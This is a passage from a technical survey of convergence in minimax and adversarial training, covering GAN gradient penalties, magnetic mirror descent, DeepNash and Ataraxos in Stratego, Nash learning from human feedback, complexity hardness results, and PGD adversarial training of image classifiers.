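The average is taken over real data, generated data or both. In the one-parameter example, where the data sits at 0 and the discriminator's slope is ψ, the penalty is γψ²/2. It pushes the discriminator to flatten its slope once the generator has reached the data, which nothing did in the original example. The eigenvalues at equilibrium become (−γ ± √(γ² − 1))/2. Their real parts are negative for every positive γ, so both players settle even though the penalty applies only to the discriminator. The rotation disappears once γ reaches 1, but a much stronger penalty slows training down again because a nearly flat discriminator gives the generator little direction.

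The penalty has to push the discriminator's slope towards zero. Mescheder and colleagues proved that training with this kind of penalty converges locally, even when the data occupy a thin slice of the space. They found that WGAN-GP, a popular method that pushes the slope towards 1, doesn't always converge. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* explains that WGAN-GP still encourages the discriminator to have a nonzero slope after the generator is perfect, and that this slope pushes the generator off the data. The same paper shows that a newer loss, which compares real and generated samples in pairs, can also fail to converge without a penalty. Mescheder and colleagues also found that adding noise to the real and generated samples works.

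A gradient penalty needs inputs that vary smoothly. It transfers easily to imitation learning, where the inputs are quantities such as a robot's joint angles. Words are discrete, so penalties for language models usually apply to the probabilities of outputs instead.

### Unequal learning rates

Giving the players different step sizes doesn't help on xy. With steps h₁ and h₂, each simultaneous update multiplies areas by 1 + h₁h₂, so training still spirals outward. Different step sizes can help if one player's payoff is curved. Suppose the attacker alone pays a penalty:

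$$f(x, y) = xy - \frac{k}{2}y^2$$

For any x, the attacker's best response is y = x/k. If the attacker learns quickly enough to stay near it, the defender is effectively minimizing x²/(2k), a bowl-shaped loss that it can descend. With k = 0.1 and a step size of 0.1 for both players, training circles indefinitely. Reducing the defender's step size to 0.01 makes training converge, with the squared distance from the equilibrium falling by about 0.9% per step on average. Also raising the attacker's step size to 1 increases this rate to 9%.

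Heusel and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, proved a general version for noisy gradients, in which training converges to a local Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by making a small change alone. The theorem doesn't require a zero-sum game, so it is one of the few here that could apply to chatbot games with separate rewards. It assumes that the discriminator converges to a minimum of its loss for any fixed generator, and that the generator converges when facing the discriminator at that minimum.

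Mescheder and colleagues note that the theorem requires the discriminator's best response to change continuously with the generator, which excludes the cases where a better update rule is most needed. In their one-parameter example, the discriminator has no best response unless the generator exactly matches the data, because a steeper slope is always better. In the filter game, the attacker's best response jumps from one attack to the other as the defender passes through an even mix, so a fast attacker would switch attacks each time. Unequal learning rates therefore work best alongside a penalty that makes the best response smooth.

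### What a penalty costs

The penalties on xy pull both players towards zero, which happens to be the equilibrium. In most games nobody knows the equilibrium beforehand, and the penalty pulls towards the wrong place. In the earlier filter game with success rates of 90% and 60%, the equilibrium probabilities are 0.6 for filter A and 0.4 for attack A. With quadratic penalties of strength k = 0.5 that pull both players towards even mixing, training settles with the defender at 0.62 and the attacker at 0.44. An attacker that sent only attack B against this defender would succeed 37.2% of the time, up from 36% at the true equilibrium.

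A smaller k reduces the error but slows training and requires smaller steps. One solution is to start with a strong penalty and gradually weaken it. Another is to keep the penalty but, each time training settles, move its centre to the strategies found and train again. In the example, the defender's probability goes from 0.62 to 0.614 to 0.601, and each round brings the pair of strategies about three times closer to equilibrium. This is the proximal point method again, with a step size of 1/k and ordinary training used to solve the small game at each step.

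### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, built the pull into the update itself. They called the method magnetic mirror descent and the reference strategy the *magnet*. At each step, a player with current strategy π_t chooses the strategy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[q_t(a)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t)$$

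Here q_t(a) is the current value of action a, ρ is the magnet, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The first penalty keeps the player near the magnet, with strength α. The second limits how far it moves in one step, and η acts as the step size. The solution is

$$\log \pi_{t+1}(a) = \frac{\log \pi_t(a) + \alpha\eta \log \rho(a) + \eta\, q_t(a)}{1 + \alpha\eta} + c$$

The constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. If α is zero, the rule is multiplicative weights, which drives play to the boundary. If α is positive, every step mixes in some of the magnet, which keeps the probability of any action the magnet includes from shrinking to zero.

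The convergence theorem covers monotone games whose gradients change at a rate of at most L. If η is no larger than α/L², the distance to the fixed point, measured by a suitable divergence, is multiplied by at most 1/(1 + ηα) at each step. For the game xy, L is 1. With squared distance in place of KL, a magnet at zero and η = α = 0.1, this bound is 1/1.01, or about 0.9901, and the actual factor equals it exactly.

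When the magnet gives every action equal probability, the fixed point is a *quantal response equilibrium*, which is generally not a Nash equilibrium. Each player favours better actions without always choosing the best one, and α sets how random the choice is. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues tried both ways of removing the bias, weakening the penalty over time and having the magnet trail behind the current strategy, though the proof covers neither variant. On four small games, including two simplified forms of poker, both variants performed about as well as or better than counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard poker-solving method whose guarantee applies to average strategies. An improved version of counterfactual regret minimisation still performed best. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) still describes the magnet method as guaranteed to reach only a quantal response equilibrium,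 which leaves some exploitability however long training runs.

### DeepNash and Stratego

The moving reference does come with a proof in *regularised Nash dynamics*, the algorithm behind DeepMind's program DeepNash. DeepNash plays Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a cycle of three stages. The algorithm first changes each player's reward to

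$$r_i - \eta \log\frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\pi_i^{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i)} + \eta \log\frac{\pi_j(a_j)}{\pi_j^{\mathrm{ref}}(a_j)}$$

where j is the opponent and η now sets the strength of the penalty. A player loses reward for choosing an action more often than its reference strategy would, and its opponent gains the same amount, so the game stays zero-sum. Next, the players learn in this modified game by raising the probability of actions that do better than average. In continuous time, their divergence from the modified game's unique fixed point shrinks exponentially, at a rate of at least η. Finally, that fixed point becomes the new reference. Repeating the cycle leads to a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

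Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, where one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. At equilibrium, both play heads half the time. When the reference strategy plays heads 99.9% of the time and η = 0.2, the first cycle ends with one player choosing heads 89.6% of the time and the other 26.3%. Both are still far from 50%, so further cycles are needed.

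DeepNash runs the same cycle with a neural network that plays against itself. It kept η at 0.2 and replaced the reference every 10,000 training steps at first and every 100,000 later. At each replacement, it blended the old reward into the new one to avoid sudden changes. The network still gave a small probability to every legal move, including blunders that a patient opponent could wait for. Further training that excluded the rarest moves reduced this problem.

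DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight Stratego programs. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on the Gravon website and placed third in both the annual and all-time rankings. Perolat and colleagues describe this as convergence to an approximate Nash equilibrium, but they say that computing a best response during training is intractable in Stratego. The evidence for convergence is therefore DeepNash's playing strength rather than a measurement of its exploitability.

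Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, who built a rival program called Ataraxos, argue in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that the Gravon result is weak evidence about DeepNash's weaknesses. Most of the site's strongest players had left by then, and DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a flaw and keep exploiting it. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

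Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, had 20 games over three weeks to find a weakness in Ataraxos, and he knew that the program wouldn't adapt. He won 1, drew 4 and lost 15. His failure to find an exploit doesn't prove that none exists, but the match comes closer than ranked play to testing the defender against a best response.

Ataraxos uses a strong penalty and large updates early in training, then reduces both together. The theorem for magnetic mirror descent suggests a reason for this, since the largest step it allows is proportional to the strength of the penalty. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues found that weakening the penalty too slowly left the program underdeveloped. Weakening it too quickly gave rapid early gains, but the program's play then lost variety, which stopped further learning and often made the program easy to exploit. Training cost less than $8,000, compared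 with the $3 million to $4.5 million they estimated for DeepNash.

### Ordinary reinforcement learning with enough randomness

Like magnetic mirror descent, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, limits the size of each update and usually includes a bonus for randomness. In the 2022 experiments, PPO with default settings didn't reliably become less exploitable with more training. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, suspected the settings were the cause. They did 7,000 training runs of seven algorithms on five games small enough to compute exploitability exactly, and started PPO with the stronger randomness bonus used for magnetic mirror descent. Tuned PPO did about as well as magnetic mirror descent. More elaborate game-theoretic algorithms, including regularised Nash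 dynamics, didn't beat either of them.

This is encouraging for developers who already use PPO, but the comparison was limited. Four of the five games were hidden-move versions of noughts and crosses or the board game Hex, and training stopped at 10 million steps, when all the algorithms were probably still improving. Rudolph and colleagues don't consider their hypothesis proved.

Proofs are also weaker for policy-gradient methods in games with hidden information. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar proved only *best-iterate* convergence to a regularised equilibrium, which means that some model produced during training gets close to the equilibrium, but not necessarily the last one.

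### Last-iterate results from 2026

Recent work on matrix games tries to remove the penalty or reduce the information players need. In *regret matching*, a player uses each action in proportion to how much they regret not having used it. Common versions can fail to converge even when each player has only three actions. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) proves that one variant converges to a single Nash equilibrium in every zero-sum matrix game, at an exponential rate, without restarts or changed payoffs. *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (2026) also avoids penalties. It uses an older learning process from evolutionary game theory and allows for noisy payoffs.

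Real players often see only the payoff of the action they took, which researchers call *bandit feedback*. To estimate an action's value without bias, a player divides the observed payoff by the probability of choosing that action, which makes estimates for rare actions extremely noisy. *The Harder Path* (2026) adds a penalty that makes the game strongly monotone, and describes the same tradeoff as in the filter example, where accuracy is given up for speed. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) obtains a last-iterate rate of 1/√t when each player also sees what its opponent did. This assumption is mild in co-training because the developer records both sides of every exchange.

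### Preference games for language models

*Nash learning from human feedback* is the closest application of these theorems to chatbots. Standard preference training gives every answer a single score, which can't represent a population in which most people prefer answer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. Nash learning instead has two models answer the same prompt and rewards each by the probability that a person would prefer its answer to the other's. One model's gain is the other's loss, so the matrix-game theory applies, with one action for every possible answer.

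These games usually include a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalty gives each player a strictly curved objective, so the game has exactly one equilibrium. Paulus and colleagues rely on the same kind of penalty in their attacker-defender game. The equilibrium is that of the regularised game, so even players trained to it perfectly remain somewhat exploitable under the original preferences.

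Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, applied extragradient steps to this problem. They proved exponential last-iterate convergence to the regularised equilibrium and slower, polynomial convergence to the original one. In their experiments, EGPO models won more pairwise comparisons than baselines trained for the same number of passes through the data. Chen, Zhou and Du (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, dropped the penalty and used an optimistic version of multiplicative weights. After an initial period, its last iterate converges exponentially to the original equilibrium, provided there is an equilibrium in which every answer has positive probability. This is a strong condition for language models, because most strings of text are bad answers to any given question, and an answer that is worse than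 another against every possible rival has zero probability in every equilibrium.

Proofs that treat each answer's probability as a separate number also ignore the network that produces those probabilities. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses parametrised policies instead. It proves that simple self-play converges in its last iterate with high probability, but the analysis also suggests that its stability may be limited. The paper therefore places self-play inside a proximal point scheme, proves that the combination converges, and tests a practical version on large language models. All of these preference games are symmetric, so one model can play both sides. An attacker and a defender have different jobs and rewards, so a method that settles one model against a copy of itself may not settle them.

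## What can be proved when the players are neural networks

Most of the convergence theorems for extragradient steps, optimistic steps and penalties assume a convex-concave payoff, which neural networks rarely have. Even a single trained weight can break this assumption. Suppose the defender in the filter game runs filter A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and trains θ. Against an attacker that favours one attack, the success rate is an S-shaped curve in θ, convex on one side of its midpoint and concave on the other.

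The order of moves can then matter, as it did for the guard and the intruder, and there may be no pure equilibrium for training to reach.

### Games with no pure equilibrium

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, give an example of a game with no pure-strategy equilibrium, not even a local one. The defender minimizes f(x, y) = sin(x + y) and the attacker maximizes it. Whatever the attacker plays, the defender can bring the sine down to −1, and whatever the defender plays, the attacker can bring it up to 1, so at least one player can always gain by moving. A local equilibrium would require both gradients to vanish, which happens only at a peak or a trough of the sine. But the defender gains by moving slightly away from a peak, and the attacker gains by moving slightly away from a trough.

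The same thing happens in adversarial training when the generator can't match the data. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) considers data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ above 1. The generator outputs wz + u, where z is standard normal noise and |w| can't exceed 1, so its output is always too narrow. In the Wasserstein version of the game, the discriminator gives each point a score D, whose slope can't exceed 1. The payoff is the average score of the real data minus the average score of the generated data.

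The generator's worst case is best at w = 1 and u = 0, where its output has the right centre and as much spread as the limit allows. The real data is still more spread out, so the discriminator's best response is D(z) = |z|, which gives higher scores to points further from the centre. The generator can then raise its average score by shifting all its output to one side. Equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game always have the best worst case, so the generator would be leaving the only position that could have been part of an equilibrium.

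If the data is narrower than the generator's output (σ below 1 and |w| at least 1), the game does have an equilibrium. The discriminator's best response is −|z|, which penalises points far from the centre, so the generator cannot improve its payoff by changing w. Whether a pure equilibrium exists can therefore depend on whether the generator's output is too wide or too narrow for the data.

Farnia and Ozdaglar also tested whether trained networks were at a Nash equilibrium, where the generator can't lower its loss while the discriminator stays fixed. They trained three standard image generators on two datasets for 200,000 steps, then froze each discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. In all six runs, the generator's loss fell rapidly and its images lost their quality. The networks had therefore not been at a Nash equilibrium, and the good images had depended on the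 discriminator continuing to train.

They proposed a *proximal equilibrium* for this situation, in which the discriminator may adjust after the generator moves, with a penalty that grows with the square of the adjustment. They proved that the best generator in a Wasserstein game is part of such an equilibrium.

### Rival definitions of a local solution

Researchers who give up on global equilibria usually look for local ones, but they disagree about what counts as one. Jin and colleagues argue that local Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain from a small change while the other stays fixed, is the wrong test for most machine learning, because one player moves first and the other responds. They instead define a *local minimax point*, where the attacker is at a local best response and the defender cannot gain from a small move once the attacker has readjusted nearby.

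One of their examples shows the difference:

$$f(x, y) = -x^2 + 5xy - y^2$$

At (0, 0), the defender can lower the payoff to −x² by moving to x while the attacker stays at 0, so (0, 0) is not a local Nash equilibrium. But the attacker's best response to x is y = 2.5x, which raises the payoff to 5.25x². Any move therefore leaves the defender worse off once the attacker responds, so (0, 0) is a local minimax point.

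Whether training converges depends on which player learns faster. At equal speeds, the eigenvalues at (0, 0) are ±i√21, so simultaneous updates spiral outward. If the attacker learns faster by any factor, training that starts near (0, 0) converges to it, provided the steps are small enough. If the defender learns faster, training moves away. A converged run would pass a test for local minimax but fail one for local Nash equilibrium. The local minimax test is more relevant for a chatbot that attackers can study after its release, because it lets the attacker respond to the defender's choice.

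Jin and colleagues proved a general version of this. As the ratio of the attacker's speed to the defender's grows without limit, the stable points of gradient descent-ascent become exactly the local minimax points, except in degenerate cases where the payoff is flat in some direction for the attacker. At any fixed ratio, training can miss local minimax points in some games, and in others it can settle at points that aren't local solutions whichever player moves first.

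The best defence overall may not be a local solution of any kind. For example, let f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos y, with y between −2π and 2π. At x = 0, the attacker's best choices are y = π and y = −π, which both give a payoff of 1. Moving x in either direction makes one of those attacks stronger, so x = 0 has the best worst case. But against y = π alone, the defender's gradient is 0.2π, so the defender would move away from x = 0. As in the filter game, the safest position is where two different attacks work equally well, and following the gradient against only one of them leads away from that position.

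*Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) lists five competing solution concepts and suggests that having so many is a sign that solving general games may be too ambitious. *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* (2023) proposes another.

### The cost of finding a stationary point

A weaker goal is an approximate stationary point, where each player's gradient indicates at most a small gain in any allowed direction. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) determines how hard such a point is to find. The problem is to find a point where neither player can gain more than ε by moving a distance of at most δ.

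If δ is tiny, every point is a solution, because the payoff can't change by ε over so short a distance. If δ is comparable to the size of the whole space, there may be no solution, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. In between, for δ up to √(2ε/L), where L limits how fast the gradient changes, a solution always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete.

PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. In the standard example, up to 2^N points form separate paths and loops, and a short program computes the neighbours of any point. You are given one end of a path and must find another endpoint. The path must end somewhere, but following it could take about 2^N steps. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for everything in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum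 table is PPAD-complete. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem or proved that none exists.

The 2020 proof needed *coupled constraints*, in which one player's allowed choices depend on the other's current choice. An attacker's weights don't restrict a defender's weights, so the proof didn't cover ordinary co-training. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) explains why the constraints were so hard to remove. Hardness proofs for Nash equilibria usually make one player imitate the other. This is difficult in a zero-sum game, because whenever one player gains by imitating, the other gains by moving away. Coupled constraints solve this by forcing the players' choices to stay close together. According to *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024), they can make the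 problem PPAD-hard even with a bilinear payoff.

In February 2026 Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved PPAD-hardness for independent constraints, where each variable can take any value between 0 and 1. Their game encodes a logic circuit. Each node of the circuit has its own variables, and its value is 1 if the two players' choices there are far apart and 0 if they are close. Every solution to the game gives a solution to one of two PPAD-hard problems. If every node obeys its logic gate, the players have solved a circuit problem. Otherwise they are close at some node where they should be far apart, and their position there solves a second problem built into the payoff.

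Three more results followed within months:

- In May, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, removed the assumption about PPAD for algorithms that learn about the payoff only by computing its value and gradient at chosen points. With d variables per player, such an algorithm needs a number of these queries that is exponential in d, even when ε shrinks only polynomially as d grows. Unlimited computation between queries doesn't help. Ordinary gradient descent on a single loss needs only about 1/ε² queries.
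- In June, two groups independently proved PPAD-hardness for quadratic payoffs. The payoff xᵀAy is easy, but adding products of a player's own variables, such as x₁x₂, can make the problem hard. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, showed that this holds even if each variable appears in at most three terms. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete when two teams of two play each other and teammates share a payoff but randomise independently.
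- In October, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, showed that difficulty begins with a single number per player. They proved hardness for CLS, a class inside PPAD that captures the difficulty of finding stationary points in ordinary minimisation. Unless every problem in CLS is easy, no algorithm can find a solution in time polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy. A rough answer is still easy with two variables, because you can search a grid.

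The main open case is a small, fixed error ε, which a developer might accept. The PPAD proofs for many variables require ε to shrink as the game grows. Anagnostides and colleagues describe the fixed-error case as an important open question for teams of constant size. For games with one number per player, the new result doesn't settle whether the problem is PPAD-hard.

All of these theorems concern the worst case. They rule out an efficient method that works for every smooth payoff, though the PPAD and CLS results do so only if some problems in those classes cannot be solved efficiently. The payoffs in the proofs encode circuits and long paths, and nobody has shown that a chatbot safety game contains anything similar.

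### Loops that attract training

Training can also settle into a pattern that isn't a solution. This can happen even when the game has a local Nash equilibrium that attracts training from nearby. Consider

$$f(x, y) = xy + c(x) - c(y), \qquad c(z) = \frac{z^2}{20} - \frac{z^4}{24} + \frac{z^6}{150}$$

The point (0, 0) is a local Nash equilibrium and the only point where both gradients vanish. The xy term makes the players rotate around it. Near zero, c pulls them inward; farther out it pushes them outward, and farther still it pulls them back in. With very small steps, runs that start within a distance of about 1 settle at the equilibrium, and all others end up circling it at a distance of about 2. Extragradient and optimistic updates do the same, because all these methods follow nearly the same path when the steps are small.

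Hsieh et al. (2021), in *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms*, proved that a wide class of popular methods can converge, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, to sets that are neither optimal nor stationary. They also found such sets in simple two-variable games. A training run that has settled down therefore hasn't necessarily found a solution. The result doesn't imply that every game has such a set, or that training will reach one from every starting point.

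### The impossibility theorem

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proves that no continuous learning rule can avoid all unwanted long-run behaviour, such as these loops, in every game. There is a game for which every continuous learning process has some long-run behaviour outside the set of Nash equilibria. The theorem covers processes in continuous time, and a similar result holds for step-by-step updates that depend continuously on the current strategies.

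The proof uses the shape of the equilibrium set, which in this game is a ring inside a four-dimensional strategy space with no holes. If every path led to the ring, the process would gradually shrink the whole space towards it. Continuous shrinking can't turn a space without holes into one with a hole, so there must be some paths that don't lead to the ring.

That something can be as small as one unstable resting point, so the theorem allows convergence from almost every start. The theorem also doesn't apply to zero-sum tables, because their equilibria form a convex set and so never a ring. It matters more for chatbot games with separate payoffs, although most of those won't have a ring of equilibria either.

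*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) conjectures that if every game had an easily computed learning process that converges to Nash equilibria, then every problem in the complexity class PPAD, some of which are thought to be hard, would have a fast algorithm. This *Impossibility Conjecture* is unproved.

### Payoffs that are simple in the outputs

Many training games have more structure than these worst cases. If an attacker's and a chatbot's payoffs are exactly opposed, the expected harm is linear in the attacker's probabilities for prompts and linear in the chatbot's probabilities for replies. The payoff is therefore convex-concave in the networks' outputs, though not in their weights. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* calls games with this structure *hidden convex-concave games*.

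With one weight per player, you can see what the network changes. Let the defender's output be x = F(θ) and the attacker's y = G(ψ), and suppose each output always increases with its weight. In continuous time, gradient training on the weights gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -F'(\theta)^2\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = G'(\psi)^2\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}$$

Each output moves in the same direction as it would without the network, but its speed is multiplied by the square of F′. With the S-shaped function for the filter probability p, F′ is p(1 − p). Given the same gradient with respect to p, a defender that runs filter A 99% of the time therefore moves about 640 times more slowly than one that mixes evenly.

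To see whether the players converge, replace the squared distance from equilibrium with a quantity H(x, y) whose slopes are x/F′(θ)² and y/G′(ψ)². The speeds cancel, and H changes at the rate

$$-x\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + y\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}$$

For f = xy, the rate of change of H is zero, so the circles become distorted loops and the players still never settle. Flokas and colleagues proved this recurrence for networks with many weights. Adding the penalty (k/2)x² − (k/2)y² makes the rate −k(x² + y²), so H falls until the players reach equilibrium. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* proves convergence more generally when the hidden game is strictly convex-concave. If it isn't, adding a penalty makes the players converge to the solution of a slightly different game.

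In a real network, the outputs share weights, so a step that improves one reply can make another worse. Extra width helps because a network with many more weights than outputs can usually adjust each output almost independently. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) uses this to prove that alternating gradient descent-ascent reaches a Nash equilibrium in a broad class of games between two-layer networks. The networks must be wide enough and start from suitable random weights. With high probability, the game then satisfies the *Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition* for both players, which means that a player's gradient can be small only if the player is already close to the best payoff available against its current opponent. The proof also shows that the weights move little enough to stay in the region where the condition holds.

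This is the first global convergence proof for games between two-layer networks, but chatbots fall far short of meeting its assumptions. The number of possible texts far exceeds the number of weights in any model, so a chatbot's weights cannot set the probability of every reply separately. The payoff xy also fails the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition unless a penalty adds curvature.

Another way to get a guarantee is to make the attacker's problem easy. If the payoff is concave for the attacker, known algorithms find an approximate local solution in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε and the number of variables, even when the payoff isn't convex for the defender. Jin and colleagues also analysed a defender that takes one gradient step at a time while the attacker computes a nearly best response to each update. The defender then minimises a single function, its worst-case loss. After T steps,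 the average squared gradient of a smoothed version of that loss is at most of order 1/√T, plus a term proportional to the attacker's error. When the attacker's problem isn't concave, however, this error may not be small, because gradient ascent may stop at a weak attack.

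## Classifiers trained against an attack recomputed at every step

The guarantee from Jin and colleagues requires an attacker that finds a nearly best response to every version of the defender. Image classifiers come closest to this in practice. Their attackers change an image slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. A short search can find a damaging change for each image, and the training program can repeat that search from scratch whenever the classifier changes, so the attacker doesn't have to be a network that learns over the whole run. Researchers call this approach *adversarial training*.

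### The training loop

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the problem as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, x for an image and y for its correct label. The loss L is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker adds a perturbation δ from an allowed set S. In most of these experiments, S contains every perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most ε = 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The classifier's weights are set first, and the attacker then chooses δ to maximize L, as in a Stackelberg equilibrium.

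The attacker searches with *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss here. It starts from a random perturbation and repeats

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(\theta, x + \delta, y))\big)$$

Each repetition moves every pixel value by α in whichever direction raises the loss, then caps each pixel's total change at ε. After the last repetition, the classifier takes one gradient step to lower its loss on the perturbed images. The program discards the perturbations and goes on to the next batch.

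Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps with α = 2 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With ordinary training, their wide network correctly labelled 95.2% of unaltered test images but only 3.5% after a 20-step PGD attack. Adversarial training lowered the first figure to 87.3% and raised the second, called *robust accuracy*, to 45.8%.

This kind of training can also produce a useless defender. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some learned to give every image the same label, which no perturbation can change. Ordinary training could make the same networks accurate.

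### Danskin's theorem

The classifier's step treats the perturbation as fixed, even though a different classifier would face a different attack. Danskin's theorem explains when this is legitimate. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one image and φ(θ) for its maximum over all allowed perturbations. If g is smooth in θ, S is closed and bounded, and a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

$$\nabla \varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta^*)$$

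For the earlier payoff xy − (k/2)y², the defender's worst-case loss was x²/(2k), which has slope x/k. Differentiating the payoff with respect to x, with y held fixed at the attacker's best response of x/k, also gives x/k.

A defender that follows this gradient is descending a single function, its own worst-case loss, so it avoids most of the circling. Take f = xy again, with y limited to values between −1 and 1. The attacker's best response is always 1 or −1, and the worst-case loss is |x|. From x = 1 with steps of 0.1, the defender reaches 0 in ten steps and then stays within 0.1 of it, because the recomputed attack reverses as soon as x changes sign. With simultaneous updates, the attacker would still be pushing the defender in the old direction when x reached 0. The recomputed attacks keep switching between 1 and −1, but this doesn't matter because the developer keeps only the classifier.

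Ties between attacks are harder to deal with. When several perturbations attain the maximum, the theorem gives the rate at which the worst-case loss changes as θ moves in a direction h:

$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta^* \text{ best}} \; h \cdot \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta^*)$$

A step therefore lowers the worst-case loss only if it lowers the loss for every best attack. Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary that a step against any single best attack is enough, as long as its gradient isn't zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which such a step raises the worst-case loss whatever the learning rate. The same thing happens at the even mix in the filter game, where training against attack A alone makes attack B more likely to succeed.

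Latorre and colleagues proposed a corrected direction, which made robustness rise faster early in training on CIFAR-10. Standard PGD training still did better for networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, both very common. The researchers acknowledge that current theory can't explain why.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker finds the true maximum, which PGD can't guarantee on a non-concave loss. Mądry and colleagues offered experimental evidence that PGD gets close. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many perturbations that were far apart but had very similar losses. As they point out, a rare and much stronger attack could still exist, but gradient methods would have trouble finding it.

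### One step per attack

It matters that the classifier takes only a small step before the attacker searches again. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) proved that training the classifier to completion on each attack can fail to converge, even for a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and checks whether the total is positive.

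Suppose a feature averages 0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other, and the attacker can shift it by 0.02. The attack swaps the two averages, so a classifier that trains fully on the perturbed data gives the feature a weight of the opposite sign. The next attack shifts the feature the other way, and the weight flips again.

Balcan and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 2,000 such features and one reliable feature that predicts the label 70% of the time. Alternating between attack and training gave 100% accuracy on unaltered data and 0% robust accuracy. They also trained a classifier with the formula for the worst attack built into its loss, so that the attack changed whenever the weights did. It scored 70% on both measures because it relied almost entirely on the reliable feature.

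The same effect appeared in a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. With one gradient step per attack, alternating training was about as robust as training with the built-in formula. A second step on the same attack lowered robust accuracy by about ten percentage points, and a third brought the total drop to almost twenty.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Seven PGD steps make training roughly seven times slower, so researchers have long wanted to use just one. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) starts from the unaltered image and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained against this attack labelled 95.1% of images correctly under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. Its accuracy was higher under FGSM than on unaltered images (90.3%) because the perturbations had become so predictable that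 they helped the classifier.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that this failure happens suddenly, with a reasonably robust network losing all its robustness within a couple of passes through the training data. They named this *catastrophic overfitting* and tested which one-step attacks cause it. All the networks below were trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and tested against PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts.

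| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the unaltered image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with early stopping | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
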